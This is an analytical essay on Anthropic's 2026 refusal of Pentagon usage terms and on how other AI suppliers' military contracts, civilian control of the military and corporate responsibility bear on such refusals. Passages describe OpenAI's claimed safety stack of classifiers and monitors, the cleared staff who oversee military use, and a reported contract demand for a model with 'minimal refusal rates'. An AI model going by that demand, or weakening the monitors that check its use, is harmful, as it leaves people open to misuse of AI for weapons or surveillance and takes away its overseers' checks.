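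OpenAI also said the Department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. No law requires this restriction, and Anthropic's policy for the Department had allowed foreign intelligence analysis. But the published contract language does not contain the promise. In March The Intercept (2026) quoted Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, who said of OpenAI's terms, "I'm not confident in the language at all". He noted that excluding these agencies would apparently keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work. Carson is not neutral, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

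### Where OpenAI's models run, and what the company controls

OpenAI's strongest claims concern how it delivers its models. The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices", meaning computers in or near the equipment they serve, such as a drone's own processor. No law requires cloud-only delivery. OpenAI argues that this restriction rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on board.

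The argument is partly right. A drone cannot use a model in a data centre once the enemy has jammed its radio link. But it can while the link works, and a model in the cloud could also choose targets for weapons that simpler software steers. Cloud hosting does nothing to prevent surveillance, because data centres are well suited to profiling large populations.

OpenAI also says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and monitors that run alongside the model. It runs and updates classifiers, programs that detect forbidden requests, and says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government as a further check. If the Department breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract.

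If this description is accurate, OpenAI has much more power over the Department's use of its models than Anthropic had through its contract alone. On the same day that the Department accused Anthropic of wanting a veto, it signed with OpenAI, which says it runs its own filters on a service for the military. Hegseth's January memorandum had called for models free of usage policy constraints on lawful military work. Either OpenAI's filters let every lawful request through, or the Department accepted from OpenAI the kind of limit it had told suppliers to remove.

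Outsiders can't tell which, because the published clauses do not mention the filters. The Intercept sued for the Department's AI contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, including an amended OpenAI contract dated 27 February. The government had redacted its "System Oversight" section in full. The amendment confirms that OpenAI engineers will work inside the military and can go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. Their presence does not show that they can stop the work. Six members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked OpenAI in March whether cleared staff had any way to warn company leaders who lack clearances. If they have no way to do so, an engineer could see a breach and be unable to tell anyone with the authority to end the contract.

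The Department evidently cared about refusals by the model itself. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that one version of the contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the Department agreed to remove it. The evidence is confusing, because the document isn't marked as a draft, and a government lawyer confirmed that it was the final contract but withdrew the confirmation hours later. If OpenAI's account is right, it privately rejected one of the Department's terms and kept its contract.

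### Google, xAI and the companies that followed

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had agreed by 23 February to supply its Grok models for classified systems, before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. Press accounts describe the agreement as allowing any lawful use, but neither side has published the terms.

Google followed on 27 April. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, relying on a report by The Information, described a contract that allows "any lawful government purpose". Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* cited an anonymous source who said the parties had agreed that the Department shouldn't use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The source also said that Google has no veto over how the government uses its AI.

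The reported wording may be weak in two ways. "Should not" can express an expectation without creating a duty, although only the full contract could show whether it does. The phrase about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the Department could profile Americans in bulk as long as an official supervised the work. Even the weapons limit would then add little to Directive 3000.09. Tom's Hardware reported that Google must also help modify its AI, so Google may have less control over its model's refusals than OpenAI claims to have.

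Google does limit what it builds itself. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. A company can make such a decision without any contract term, but the decision does not restrict how the Department uses the Gemini models it already has.

On 1 May the Department announced agreements with eight companies covering its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and describes the permitted use only as "lawful operational use". Oracle joined the list later the same day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Department does not appear to have added a ninth company by early December.

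| Supplier | General permission | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Supplier's control over use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (its final position) | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance | Contract only |
| OpenAI, 28 February | All lawful purposes | Banned where existing rules require human control | Existing law; no "unconstrained" monitoring | By its own account, filters, cleared staff and cloud-only hosting |
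| OpenAI, after 2 March | No published change | No published change | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | No published change |
| Google (press reports) | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not", without appropriate human oversight | Possibly the same wording | No veto; must help modify its AI |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX (press reports) | Any lawful purpose | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
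| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection | Lawful operational use | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked for the full text of all eight agreements, whether their terms were identical, and whether OpenAI's language had changed between February and May. The Department does not appear to have published an answer. OpenAI's spokesman told The Intercept in September that the signed agreement still reflected all three red lines. He summarized one as a rule that nobody may use the technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", which is stricter than the published clause.

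### Amodei's memo and the employees' letters

Amodei attacked the OpenAI deal in a memo to his staff on 27 February, which The Information published the following week. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes parts of the memo. Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater", and said much of what the two were telling the public was "just straight up lies". He believed the Department disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported President Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept to its red lines.

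He wrote this about a rival that had just won the Department's business, before OpenAI published any of the contract and before the amendment on purchased data. Still, the published text supports part of his complaint. OpenAI told the public that its models would not direct autonomous weapons, but the contract forbids this only where another rule requires human control. Nobody outside the deal can judge the charge of "theater" while the oversight section is secret.

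OpenAI argues that a promise is worth little if the supplier cannot check whether the customer keeps it. It said that other labs had reduced their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies, and that its own approach was more enforceable. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic, which had a clearer ban on weapons than OpenAI but almost no means of detecting a breach. OpenAI says its own means of detection are better. But if its filters blocked a weapons task that the contract allows, the Department could complain that it was not getting "all lawful purposes", and the contract's wording would matter again.

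OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and asked the Department to offer every lab the same terms.

On 27 April more than 560 Google employees published an open letter urging their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject this kind of classified military work. News that Google had signed the deal emerged within hours. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with 2018, when a staff revolt led Google to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. This time Google's leaders did not give way. The company said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium of leading AI labs" serving national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

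Another 38 people who work at major AI companies filed a brief in Anthropic's lawsuit. They were concerned that the government's response to the refusal would discourage experts from discussing the technology's potential for "catastrophic misuse".

### The replacement argument

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Department had many other vendors. A common argument against refusing is that if another vendor will do the work, a refusal changes only who gets paid. On this view, Anthropic loses the contract, the Department gets a model without the restrictions, and Americans have no more protection than before.

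The argument that a refusal achieves nothing because another supplier will step in assumes that the other supplier's model is about as good, that the Department can switch quickly, and that the refusal has no effect on the terms other suppliers get. If all three are true, the argument is hard to rebut by pointing to consequences. A company might still refuse because it does not want to take part, whatever others do.

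Michael has said that the substitutes are at least as good. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him saying that users of Palantir's Maven system liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Michael had led the negotiations and had good reason to call the change a success. His users were also probably comparing new ChatGPT models with an older Claude, since the Department had little reason to install new versions of a model it was removing. Even with these caveats, his account suggests that the replacements worked well enough for the military to keep Maven running.

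An official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. He blamed the Department's platform, which did not let him build agents or connect the model to his inbox, so the time difference is not clear evidence that Claude is a better model.

The government's interest in Mythos is better evidence that the suppliers' models were not interchangeable. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, a month after the designation, and offered it for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports cited in the court's order, NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Department, began deploying it, and the White House budget office worked on rules to let other agencies use it. Officials apparently thought that nothing else available in April was as good for some cybersecurity work.

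Such a lead may not last. Michael said the leading company can change every month, "maybe every week", so a refusal by the company with the best model can matter a great deal for a short time. Mythos also shows that the Department needed a substitute only for particular jobs. Profiling Americans in bulk, for example, would not require the best model for finding software flaws.

### How long the switch took

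The 180-day removal order of March gave the Department until about the end of August. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reports the same target. The Department missed that target by about a month, so the whole switch took about seven months. Some work moved much sooner. Michael said on 10 September that everything on Maven had switched "months ago".

Signing a new supplier also did not make its model available to users immediately. OpenAI and xAI had both agreed to classified work by the end of February, but their models did not join Gemini on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform until 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

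The Department has not published the cost of switching. Trade associations told the court that contractors had seen "workflows thrown into disarray" and that some would have to re-engineer what they sell to the government. One company with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, so a single application could be switched fairly quickly.

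The refusal alone would have caused less disruption. Much of the disruption came from the orders that agencies and contractors drop Anthropic altogether. If the Department had simply let its own agreement lapse, most of the contractors could have kept using Claude.

The Department as a whole therefore could not switch quickly, but this weakens the replacement argument less than it seems to. Anyone still using Claude was presumably still subject to the two restrictions. But officials who wanted to do something Anthropic forbade could give the task to another model as soon as one was running on the right network, even if the rest of the migration was unfinished. The delay may have postponed a forbidden use by weeks or months if anyone wanted one, though the Department says it did not.

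### Whether the refusal changed other suppliers' terms

OpenAI's amendment to its contract is the best evidence that one company's refusal can affect another's terms. On 26 February Amodei complained publicly that the government could buy Americans' movement and browsing records without a warrant. OpenAI's first published text did not mention purchased data. Critics soon asked why the Department would accept limits from OpenAI that it had just rejected from Anthropic. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that, in the days after the deal, removals of the ChatGPT app rose by nearly 300 percent and Claude became the most popular app in the United States. On 2 March OpenAI and the Department added a ban that explicitly mentioned purchased data.

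The dispute more likely than not produced the amendment, or at least brought it forward. Without Anthropic's refusal, far fewer people would have been reading the contract, and customers would have had no obvious rival to reward. Critics might have found the gap anyway, though, and OpenAI has not said that Anthropic's stand or the loss of customers led to the change. It says only that it wanted to make its principles "as clear as possible".

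If so, the refusal probably won some protection in a contract that Anthropic did not sign. How much it won depends on how the Department reads "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws". The amendment also makes the Department's position harder to understand. The Department reportedly insisted that Anthropic allow analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, but within days it promised OpenAI not to use such data to track them deliberately. Perhaps officials accepted this limit because its wording was softer, or because it came from a cooperative supplier rather than one that had criticised them in public.

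No similar gain is visible on weapons. OpenAI's clause did not change, and the terms reported for Google two months later look weaker than OpenAI's. *The New York Times*, which Warren cites, reported that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections, the reverse of what a supplier hopes to achieve by refusing. The government's treatment of Anthropic may also have led other companies to ask for less, and the trade associations said their members feared the same treatment.

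The dispute may also have weakened later refusals. Michael called it a mistake to rely on one model, whichever company made it, and the Department now has several. Suppose three companies have models good enough for a task, and each has an even chance of refusing a term, regardless of what the others do. All three would refuse one time in eight. With eight such companies, that falls to one time in 256. But not all eight suppliers on the Department's list offer a real substitute for Claude. Several are best known for selling computing power or chips, and Reflection had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote in July.

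The companies' decisions also affect one another, because the companies compete for the same engineers and customers and can see what the others have signed. If one refusal makes a second more likely, its effect is larger than the replacement argument implies. The Google employees asked unsuccessfully for a second refusal.

### What would show an effect

Drafts of OpenAI's contract from before and after 26 February would be the most useful documents. If the Department had offered the language on purchased data before Anthropic refused, the refusal did not produce it. If the language first appeared on 1 or 2 March, the case that the refusal had an effect would be much stronger, particularly if the negotiators mentioned Anthropic or the public reaction in their emails.

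Google's contract can also be compared with xAI's, which was agreed before the refusal became public. If Google's terms in April were no tighter than xAI's in February, Anthropic's refusal probably did not change what the Department would generally concede. Tighter terms would be harder to interpret, since Google may have bargained harder than xAI. The Intercept's documents are not yet enough to make this comparison. The Google and xAI papers contain no oversight section like OpenAI's, but such a section would most likely appear in the two companies' contracts for classified networks, which the government has not released.

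Later records could also show whether the amendment OpenAI won in March still exists. It would have been worth little if OpenAI had lost it by May.

Records of actual use would be better evidence than any contract. If the Department moved a system off Claude and then began profiling Americans with the new model, the replacement argument would hold in that case. If officials proposed such a project and dropped it because OpenAI's amended terms ruled it out, Anthropic's refusal probably protected people its own contract no longer covered. The Department's prompt logs and legal reviews might contain either kind of evidence, but most of them are probably classified.

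## The argument from civilian control of the military

Hegseth and Michael say that Anthropic had no right to refuse, because voters choose the people who control the armed forces and nobody voted for Anthropic. By their argument, the refusal would be illegitimate even if the two restrictions were wise and protected people.

### The argument and the people who make it

Hegseth wrote in his 27 February post that "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Michael later compared Claude to an aircraft. In a podcast interview transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), he recalled telling the company, "You don't tell me where I can fly a plane to." He said the Department decides that for itself when it buys a plane from Boeing or Lockheed.

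The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a research group founded by veterans of President Trump's first administration, made this argument in a brief supporting the government in the appeals court in Washington. AFPI says no other outside group filed in support of the government there. O’Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, summarised its position as being that constitutionally accountable officials must make decisions about war and that "operational control can't rest with a private permission structure". In August her colleague Thayer (2026) narrowed the claim in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that it may not become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

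CDR Salamander, a pseudonymous blogger who served with the NATO-led force in Kabul, reached the same conclusion from experience. Anthropic's terms reminded him of "national caveats", the limits governments placed on the troops they sent to Afghanistan. He describes having to plan for a district where only 100 of the 2,500 allied soldiers could go on combat missions.

A careful version of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

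1. Decisions about the use of force belong to elected officials and the people they appoint.
2. A usage restriction moves part of such a decision to the company that wrote it.
3. Nobody should hold part of such a decision without answering to voters, and company executives do not answer to them.
4. Therefore, a supplier may not restrict what the armed forces lawfully do with its product.

### Who controls the armed forces

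In its narrowest sense, civilian control means that military officers obey civilian leaders. In April 1951, President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who had publicly challenged his policy in the Korean War. Amodei is a civilian outside the chain of command and owes the Department only what the law and his company's contracts require, so his refusal was not military disobedience.

Hegseth was defending the president's discretion to choose among lawful ways of fighting. The Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, and nobody in the dispute denies that he and his appointees direct military operations. But by saying "alone", Hegseth left out Congress, whose members are also elected. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, fund the army and make rules for the armed forces. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize steel mills to keep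 up production for the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that Congress's rules may "to some unknown extent impinge upon even command functions". Congress made such a rule in 2005 when, despite the Bush administration's resistance, it limited the Defense Department's interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual.

A congressional ban on fully autonomous weapons would be civilian control just as much as an order from Hegseth permitting them. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told Hendrix that Congress, rather than the Department, should decide how much human judgment the use of force requires. This does not directly help Anthropic, because Congress has not passed such a ban, and a company cannot claim to act on behalf of a legislature that has not acted. Where Congress has not legislated, the president's appointees decide. These decisions therefore do belong to elected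 officials and their appointees, as long as "elected officials" includes Congress.

The premise covers only the use of force, though, which does not include compiling profiles of Americans from purchased records. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations told Hendrix that surveillance of citizens would fall outside the Department's traditional role. One purpose of civilian control is to stop an army from turning on its own citizens, so it is an odd reason to reject a promise not to put them under mass surveillance. Supporters of the argument could widen the premise to cover all national-security work. It would then apply to both restrictions but be somewhat less persuasive, because searching a database of browsing records has little in common with commanding troops in battle.

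Civilian leaders must also obey the law, as a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers argued in a brief supporting Anthropic. According to Newsday, the 22 signers included former secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force and Michael Hayden, a retired general and former CIA director. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) quotes the group's objection to the "misuse of powerful national security authorities by civilian political leadership" to punish a company that had displeased it. The signers also warned that sudden uncertainty about a technology embedded in military systems could disrupt planning and put soldiers at risk.

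The quoted passages are criticisms of the supply chain risk designation. They contain no argument that suppliers should be able to limit what the military does, so the brief is little help in deciding whether Anthropic's terms were legitimate. It does show that people who spent their careers exercising civilian control of the military, or serving under it, did not think that principle justified the government's response.

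### Licensing a product and commanding an army

Amodei conceded in February that the Department makes military decisions and private companies do not. He also wrote that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". To be consistent, he has to treat the two restrictions as product decisions rather than military ones.

There is a good case that a supplier the military can dismiss does not command it in any ordinary sense. A commander's order determines what soldiers must do, but Anthropic's restrictions determined only what the Department could do with Claude. The Department could still build an autonomous weapon or compile the profiles with its own software or another company's. It could also dismiss Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) noted in April that the Department had cancelled its contracts with the company.

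Government officials also helped set the limits. The restrictions were in force when the Department signed its $200 million agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, and Hegseth was already in office. Accepting a contract term is a government decision, and voters can hold the administration responsible for it. Governments routinely accept limits on their actions in return for something they want, as when they lease a base from a foreign country that restricts how they use it.

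Michael's account of the contracts suggests a weakness in this reply. He says that when he took charge of the Department's AI work he found "25 pages of restrictions", including bans on battlefield management and on defending against a missile attack, and wondered whether anyone in the Biden administration had read them. Anthropic disputes parts of his story, and it later agreed to drop most of its restrictions. But he identifies a real danger, because if purchasing staff accept terms that the Department's leaders never see, the leaders have consented only formally. The Department could solve this by requiring a senior appointee to approve every usage restriction before anyone signs the contract.

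The comparison with national caveats supports the practical part of CDR Salamander's complaint. Limits that vary between units, or between software tools, make planning harder, and a planner who forgets one may discover it at a critical moment. But elected governments imposed the caveats because they wanted a say in how their soldiers fought, so the caveats were themselves a form of civilian control. NATO tolerated them because it would often have had fewer troops otherwise. The Department faced a similar choice with Claude, except that it could replace a model with a competitor's more easily than NATO could replace a country's soldiers.

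An approval role would be different, because a company executive would then decide whether a particular operation could go ahead as planned. But by Michael's own account, not all of Anthropic's answers suggested such a role. He says he asked about using AI to tell real drones from decoys in a swarm attacking a base where a thousand soldiers were asleep, and that Anthropic's side replied, "I think we could work on that." The two sides were negotiating contract terms long before any such attack, and an exception agreed then would have left the officer at the base free to act.

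### When the Department depends on one supplier

The Department's freedom to buy elsewhere means less if nobody else sells what it needs. Newsday reported in March that Anthropic had until recently been the only company of its kind approved for classified military networks. Michael said the Department was "single-threaded on this one vendor" and that Hegseth needed time to bring in others. The appeals judges said the Department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude.

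The civilian-control argument is persuasive mostly because the military can come to depend on a company's model. A commander whose planning software runs on one model cannot replace it on the day of an attack, so a term the company wrote a year earlier may constrain him as much as an order would. Thayer argues that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or condition access creates a risk even when the vendor does not intend sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued in a post quoted by MeriTalk that once Anthropic's technology is part of sensitive military systems, the armed forces must be able to use the company's models without limits.

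However, the Department depended on Claude for work that the contract allowed. Unless it was already breaking the contract, it had no autonomous weapon or mass surveillance system running on Claude to lose. To start on either, it needed only one other capable model and did not have to replace Claude in its existing work.

This reply is weaker when a forbidden use builds on a permitted one. If analysts already use Claude to rank targets and the Department wants the same system to begin attacks without an officer's approval, the new step relies on what Claude already does. To add it, the Department would have to rebuild much of the system around another model, which could take months.

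It also matters which side tried to change the terms. Anthropic's two restrictions had applied from the start, and it offered to loosen its other terms. The Department built Claude into its operations under the original terms and then asked for new ones. If Anthropic had instead supplied Claude without restrictions for two years and then added some during a war, the Department could fairly have accused it of what economists call "hold-up", in which one party waits until the other depends on it and then demands a better deal.

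The case for limiting suppliers' right to restrict military use would be much stronger if the Department's dependence on them lasted. If one company's models stayed two years ahead of every rival's in a capability that decided battles, its usage policy would in effect set national policy on that capability, because the Department could not get an equivalent model elsewhere. The same would be true if every capable supplier adopted the same restriction, since the Department would then have to build a frontier model itself. Neither was the case in 2026. By May the Department had agreements for its classified networks with eight companies, although only some offered a real substitute for Claude. The argument from dependence was therefore stronger in February than in October, and it could become stronger again if one company gained a large lead.

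Even then, most of the risk Thayer describes comes from sudden loss of service. The Department could reduce it by requiring suppliers to give notice before withdrawing and by taking the precautions that Wei and Shu recommend. Suppliers could still ban particular uses under these measures. An official who needed a banned use would not have it, but would at least know about the gap before a war began.

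### Prices, design limits and warranties

Private companies, which don't answer to voters, often affect what an army can do. Suppose the Department has $1 billion to spend on interceptors, missiles that shoot down other missiles. At $2 million each, it can buy 500. If the manufacturer doubles the price, it can buy only 250, and commanders may have to leave some bases undefended. The price rise could lead to more deaths than an AI company's restriction on a use the Department says it does not want. People might call the manufacturer greedy, but few would say it had usurped command.

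Design choices have similar effects. Despite what Michael says about planes, an aircraft maker that chooses a small fuel tank limits where pilots can fly. Suppliers also keep rights over what they have sold. Trope (2026), in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, explains that the Department needs contractors to grant it intellectual-property rights before it can modify and upgrade its military AI systems. Government auditors have repeatedly reported that Lockheed, one of Michael's examples, holds technical data that the Department needs to maintain its F-35 fighters. Lockheed therefore affects how many of those aircraft are ready, even though it does not tell pilots where to fly.

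The claim that nobody may control any part of a military decision without answering to voters is too broad. Taken literally, it would bar companies from setting prices or refusing military work altogether, and Thayer himself accepts that they may refuse such work.

Supporters of the argument can narrow it to usage restrictions. A product's price and range limit how much an army can do with it, but officials still choose what to do. A usage restriction forbids a lawful use because the company objects to it. An engine maker may void its warranty if pilots run the engine too hot, but a commander can still order them to do so and accept the loss of the warranty. If a usage restriction prohibited running the engine that hot, the same order would breach the contract.

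This narrower claim is plausible, but neither of Anthropic's restrictions fits it neatly. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare concerns the use of force, but Amodei defended it mainly by saying that Claude was not reliable enough, which makes the ban resemble a manufacturer's safety rating. The resemblance would have been closer if he had given a warning and disclaimed responsibility, as the engine maker does. The ban on mass surveillance clearly singles out a purpose, since Amodei called the practice incompatible with democratic values. However, surveillance of citizens is the use least related to military command.

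The objection still gives a company reason to be slow to overrule officials about the ends of lawful military action. A supplier that forbade the use of its model in defending a particular ally would be making foreign policy, even if it wrote the ban into a contract years in advance. The Department would be right to refuse such a term, but the supplier would not necessarily be wrong to propose it, because officials could turn it down.

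### Starlink and the attack on Sevastopol

Ukraine has relied on Starlink, the satellite internet network run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, since early in Russia's full-scale invasion. In 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones needed a Starlink connection but had none near the target.

Accounts differ on why. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk denied this, saying that Starlink had never been active there and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to activate it as far as Sevastopol (Snopes, 2023). He wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", according to the Libertarian Institute's *Musk Comes Under Fire for Preventing Ukraine Attack on Russia*.

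Isaacson then corrected himself, saying the Ukrainians had wrongly believed that coverage reached Crimea. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout* quotes his explanation that Musk was following "a policy he had previously implemented". But the correction relies on Musk's version of events, and Euromaidan Press' *UP* relayed a report by the news site Ukrainska Pravda in which witnesses said that Musk deliberately switched off the connection during the attack. The switch-off is still disputed, but Musk himself says he turned down a request he knew was for an attack.

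| Limit | When it was set | Did the military know of it beforehand? | Did the company judge a particular attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink, by Musk's account | Before the attack | Apparently not | Yes, when Musk refused the request |
| Starlink, by the witnesses' account | During the attack | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's two restrictions | Before the Department began using Claude Gov | Yes, from the contract | No |

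The civilian-control argument is persuasive in this case. A private citizen weighed the dangers of one operation, including the risk of a wider war, and his decision determined whether it could succeed. Ukraine's elected leaders had wanted the attack. If the US government had an interest in preventing escalation with Russia, its own officials should have made that judgement and answered for it.

Musk's defenders can reply that SpaceX had no duty to extend its service, just as Anthropic had no duty to license a new use. The case is hard because both companies seem to have done the same thing by declining a request. But the circumstances were very different. Ukraine's planners had already built the attack around Starlink, did not know where coverage ended, and had no time to find a replacement. The Department knew Anthropic's terms before it built anything on Claude, and Anthropic could not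 switch off a model it had delivered.

Musk's own account also shows that setting a limit before an operation is enough only if the customer knows about it. SpaceX's terms of service described Starlink as not "designed or intended" for use with weapons, but a naval planner would not learn from such a general statement that the signal stopped short of Crimea.

If SpaceX and Ukraine had agreed in advance on where Starlink would work, Ukraine could have chosen another target or looked for another way to guide its drones, though it might not have found one because no other satellite network offered a comparable service. Ukraine would have avoided the surprise, but it would still have depended on SpaceX. In June 2023 the US Department of Defense confirmed that it had contracted with SpaceX to provide Starlink in Ukraine, but it kept the terms secret.

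## The argument from corporate responsibility

Even if a supplier can set terms without usurping command, it needs a good reason to set them. Amodei's statement of 26 February gave several, including the unreliability of today's models, gaps in the law, and the company's conscience. Others add that a business may choose what it sells. Some of these reasons would require a company to refuse, while others would only permit it to. Some stop applying when the technology or the law changes. Some would also justify refusals that Anthropic's admirers would hate.

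### The maker's knowledge of its product

In his email of 15 January, Amodei said Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The reasoning is that a maker has seen its model fail in ways that a buyer has not, and that some of these failures would kill people who never agreed to the risk. Someone who knows of such a danger should therefore not sell the product for that use until the problem is fixed.

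Sellers usually exaggerate how good their products are, so a company gains some credibility when it risks a $200 million agreement by calling its own product inadequate. That credibility is limited, because a reputation for caution also attracts customers and staff.

The best objection is that a company that knows its product's dangers has a duty to warn buyers but no right to decide how they use it. American law treats prescription drugs roughly this way. The manufacturer must tell doctors about the dangers, and a doctor may then prescribe the drug even for a purpose the regulator never approved. The Department is an expert buyer, much like a doctor, since it can test the finished weapon.

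But a warning protects people only if the buyer takes it seriously. Unlike a patient, who can refuse a drug or sue the doctor, people living near a target can neither refuse a strike nor sue over it. In his January memorandum, as Rosen quotes it, Hegseth told the Department to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". That gives a supplier some reason to doubt that its warnings will change much. Still, weighing speed against error is part of a defense official's job, and Anthropic's engineers have no special knowledge of how much harm delay would do. Their knowledge of the model supports a restriction while its faults are untested or in dispute, but much less so once officials have seen the test results and knowingly accepted the risk.

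### Sharing responsibility for the harm

Someone who lends a car to a bank robber, knowing it will be used in a robbery, shares the blame. The argument holds that a supplier must likewise refuse a customer if the customer's use would wrong people, the supplier knows this, and its product would contribute substantially to the wrong. Better models don't weaken the argument, because a more capable model contributes more.

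The fullest account of what this means for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in 2011, though they are not legally binding, as Privacy International's *United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* notes. Under Principle 11, companies are responsible for respecting human rights. According to the commentary, this responsibility holds even where a state cannot or will not meet its own human rights obligations, and it applies "over and above compliance with national laws". On this view, the legality of an action does not settle whether a company should take it.

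Suppose the Department used Claude to profile a million Americans from purchased records, and that this violated their right to privacy. Under the Principles, Anthropic would first have to establish how it was connected to the harm. If it had contributed, perhaps by adapting the model for the task, it should stop contributing and use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm. If a customer had simply used its product, it should consider how much leverage it had, how severe the abuse was, how much it needed the customer, and whether leaving would itself harm anyone's rights. It should use any leverage it had or, if it had none and couldn't gain any, consider ending the relationship. The commentary also advises companies to start early, because they can raise or lower the risks when they draft a contract, which comes close to recommending usage restrictions.

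*AI and the Dangerous Fiction of 'All Lawful Use'* (Allison-Hope and Levine, 2026) applies the Principles to the Department's demand. It argues that national law can fall short of international human rights standards, that some governments signal they will not follow their own laws, and that a company which accepts "all lawful use" from the US government will find it harder to resist the same demand from other governments. The last point is the most useful because it applies even to someone who trusts the US government completely. A company could tell a more repressive government that it accepts these terms only from democracies, but it would then be judging governments as well as uses.

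The Principles do not fit Anthropic's restrictions very well. Human rights belong to everyone, but the surveillance restriction protects only Americans. Allison-Hope and Levine consider "democratic values", Amodei's usual standard, easier to bend than human rights law. Under the Principles, companies should also avoid undermining a state's ability to meet its own human rights obligations, and a government could say that these include protecting its people from attack. Where national law conflicts with human rights standards, companies should honour the standards "within the bounds of national law", according to the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*. This supports declining a sale that the law leaves optional, but not defying a valid order to supply.

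The serious objection to the complicity argument is that it assumes the customer's use is wrong, when the officials who want that use and the lawyers who approved it disagree. Suppliers are also often only distantly connected to what their customers do, and few people would blame the Pentagon's electricity company, for example, for an unlawful air strike.

A company's responsibility depends partly on how remote it is from the abuse. The UN commentary describes the usual test for aiding a crime in international law as "knowingly providing practical assistance or encouragement that has a substantial effect". Signing a general any-lawful-use clause does not mean that a company knows of any particular abuse. But the Department reportedly asked Anthropic to allow the analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, and a supplier that agrees to a named use cannot later claim that it didn't know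 about it. The company must still judge whether the use is wrong, and it may be mistaken. Approval by government lawyers is evidence that the use is acceptable, but the NSA's warrantless wiretapping shows that such approval isn't conclusive. Refusing achieves less if a rival would do the work anyway, but the rival is then responsible for it.

### Holding the line until lawmakers act

Amodei's remark that the law "has not yet caught up" supports a more modest argument. Congress has not decided whether agencies may use AI to profile Americans from purchased records. If agencies begin now, the profiles will exist before Congress has voted on them, and deleting them later will not restore a job that someone lost because of one. A supplier that declines to help leaves legislators with a real choice, and it doesn't have to claim to be wiser than they are. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's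 *Anthropic's line in the sand* praises the company on roughly these grounds, because its position "insists that the debate must happen".

But somebody has to decide whether the law has a gap. Congress may have left a practice alone because it approves, cannot agree, or did not notice, and a company that dislikes the practice will be inclined to see an oversight. A temporary restriction can also last for decades if Congress never acts. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, objects that choosing bombing targets with AI is a question for legislatures and treaties, and should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". Rosen writes that companies such as Anthropic have tried to fill the gaps with usage policies, and that contracts are no substitute for proper governance.

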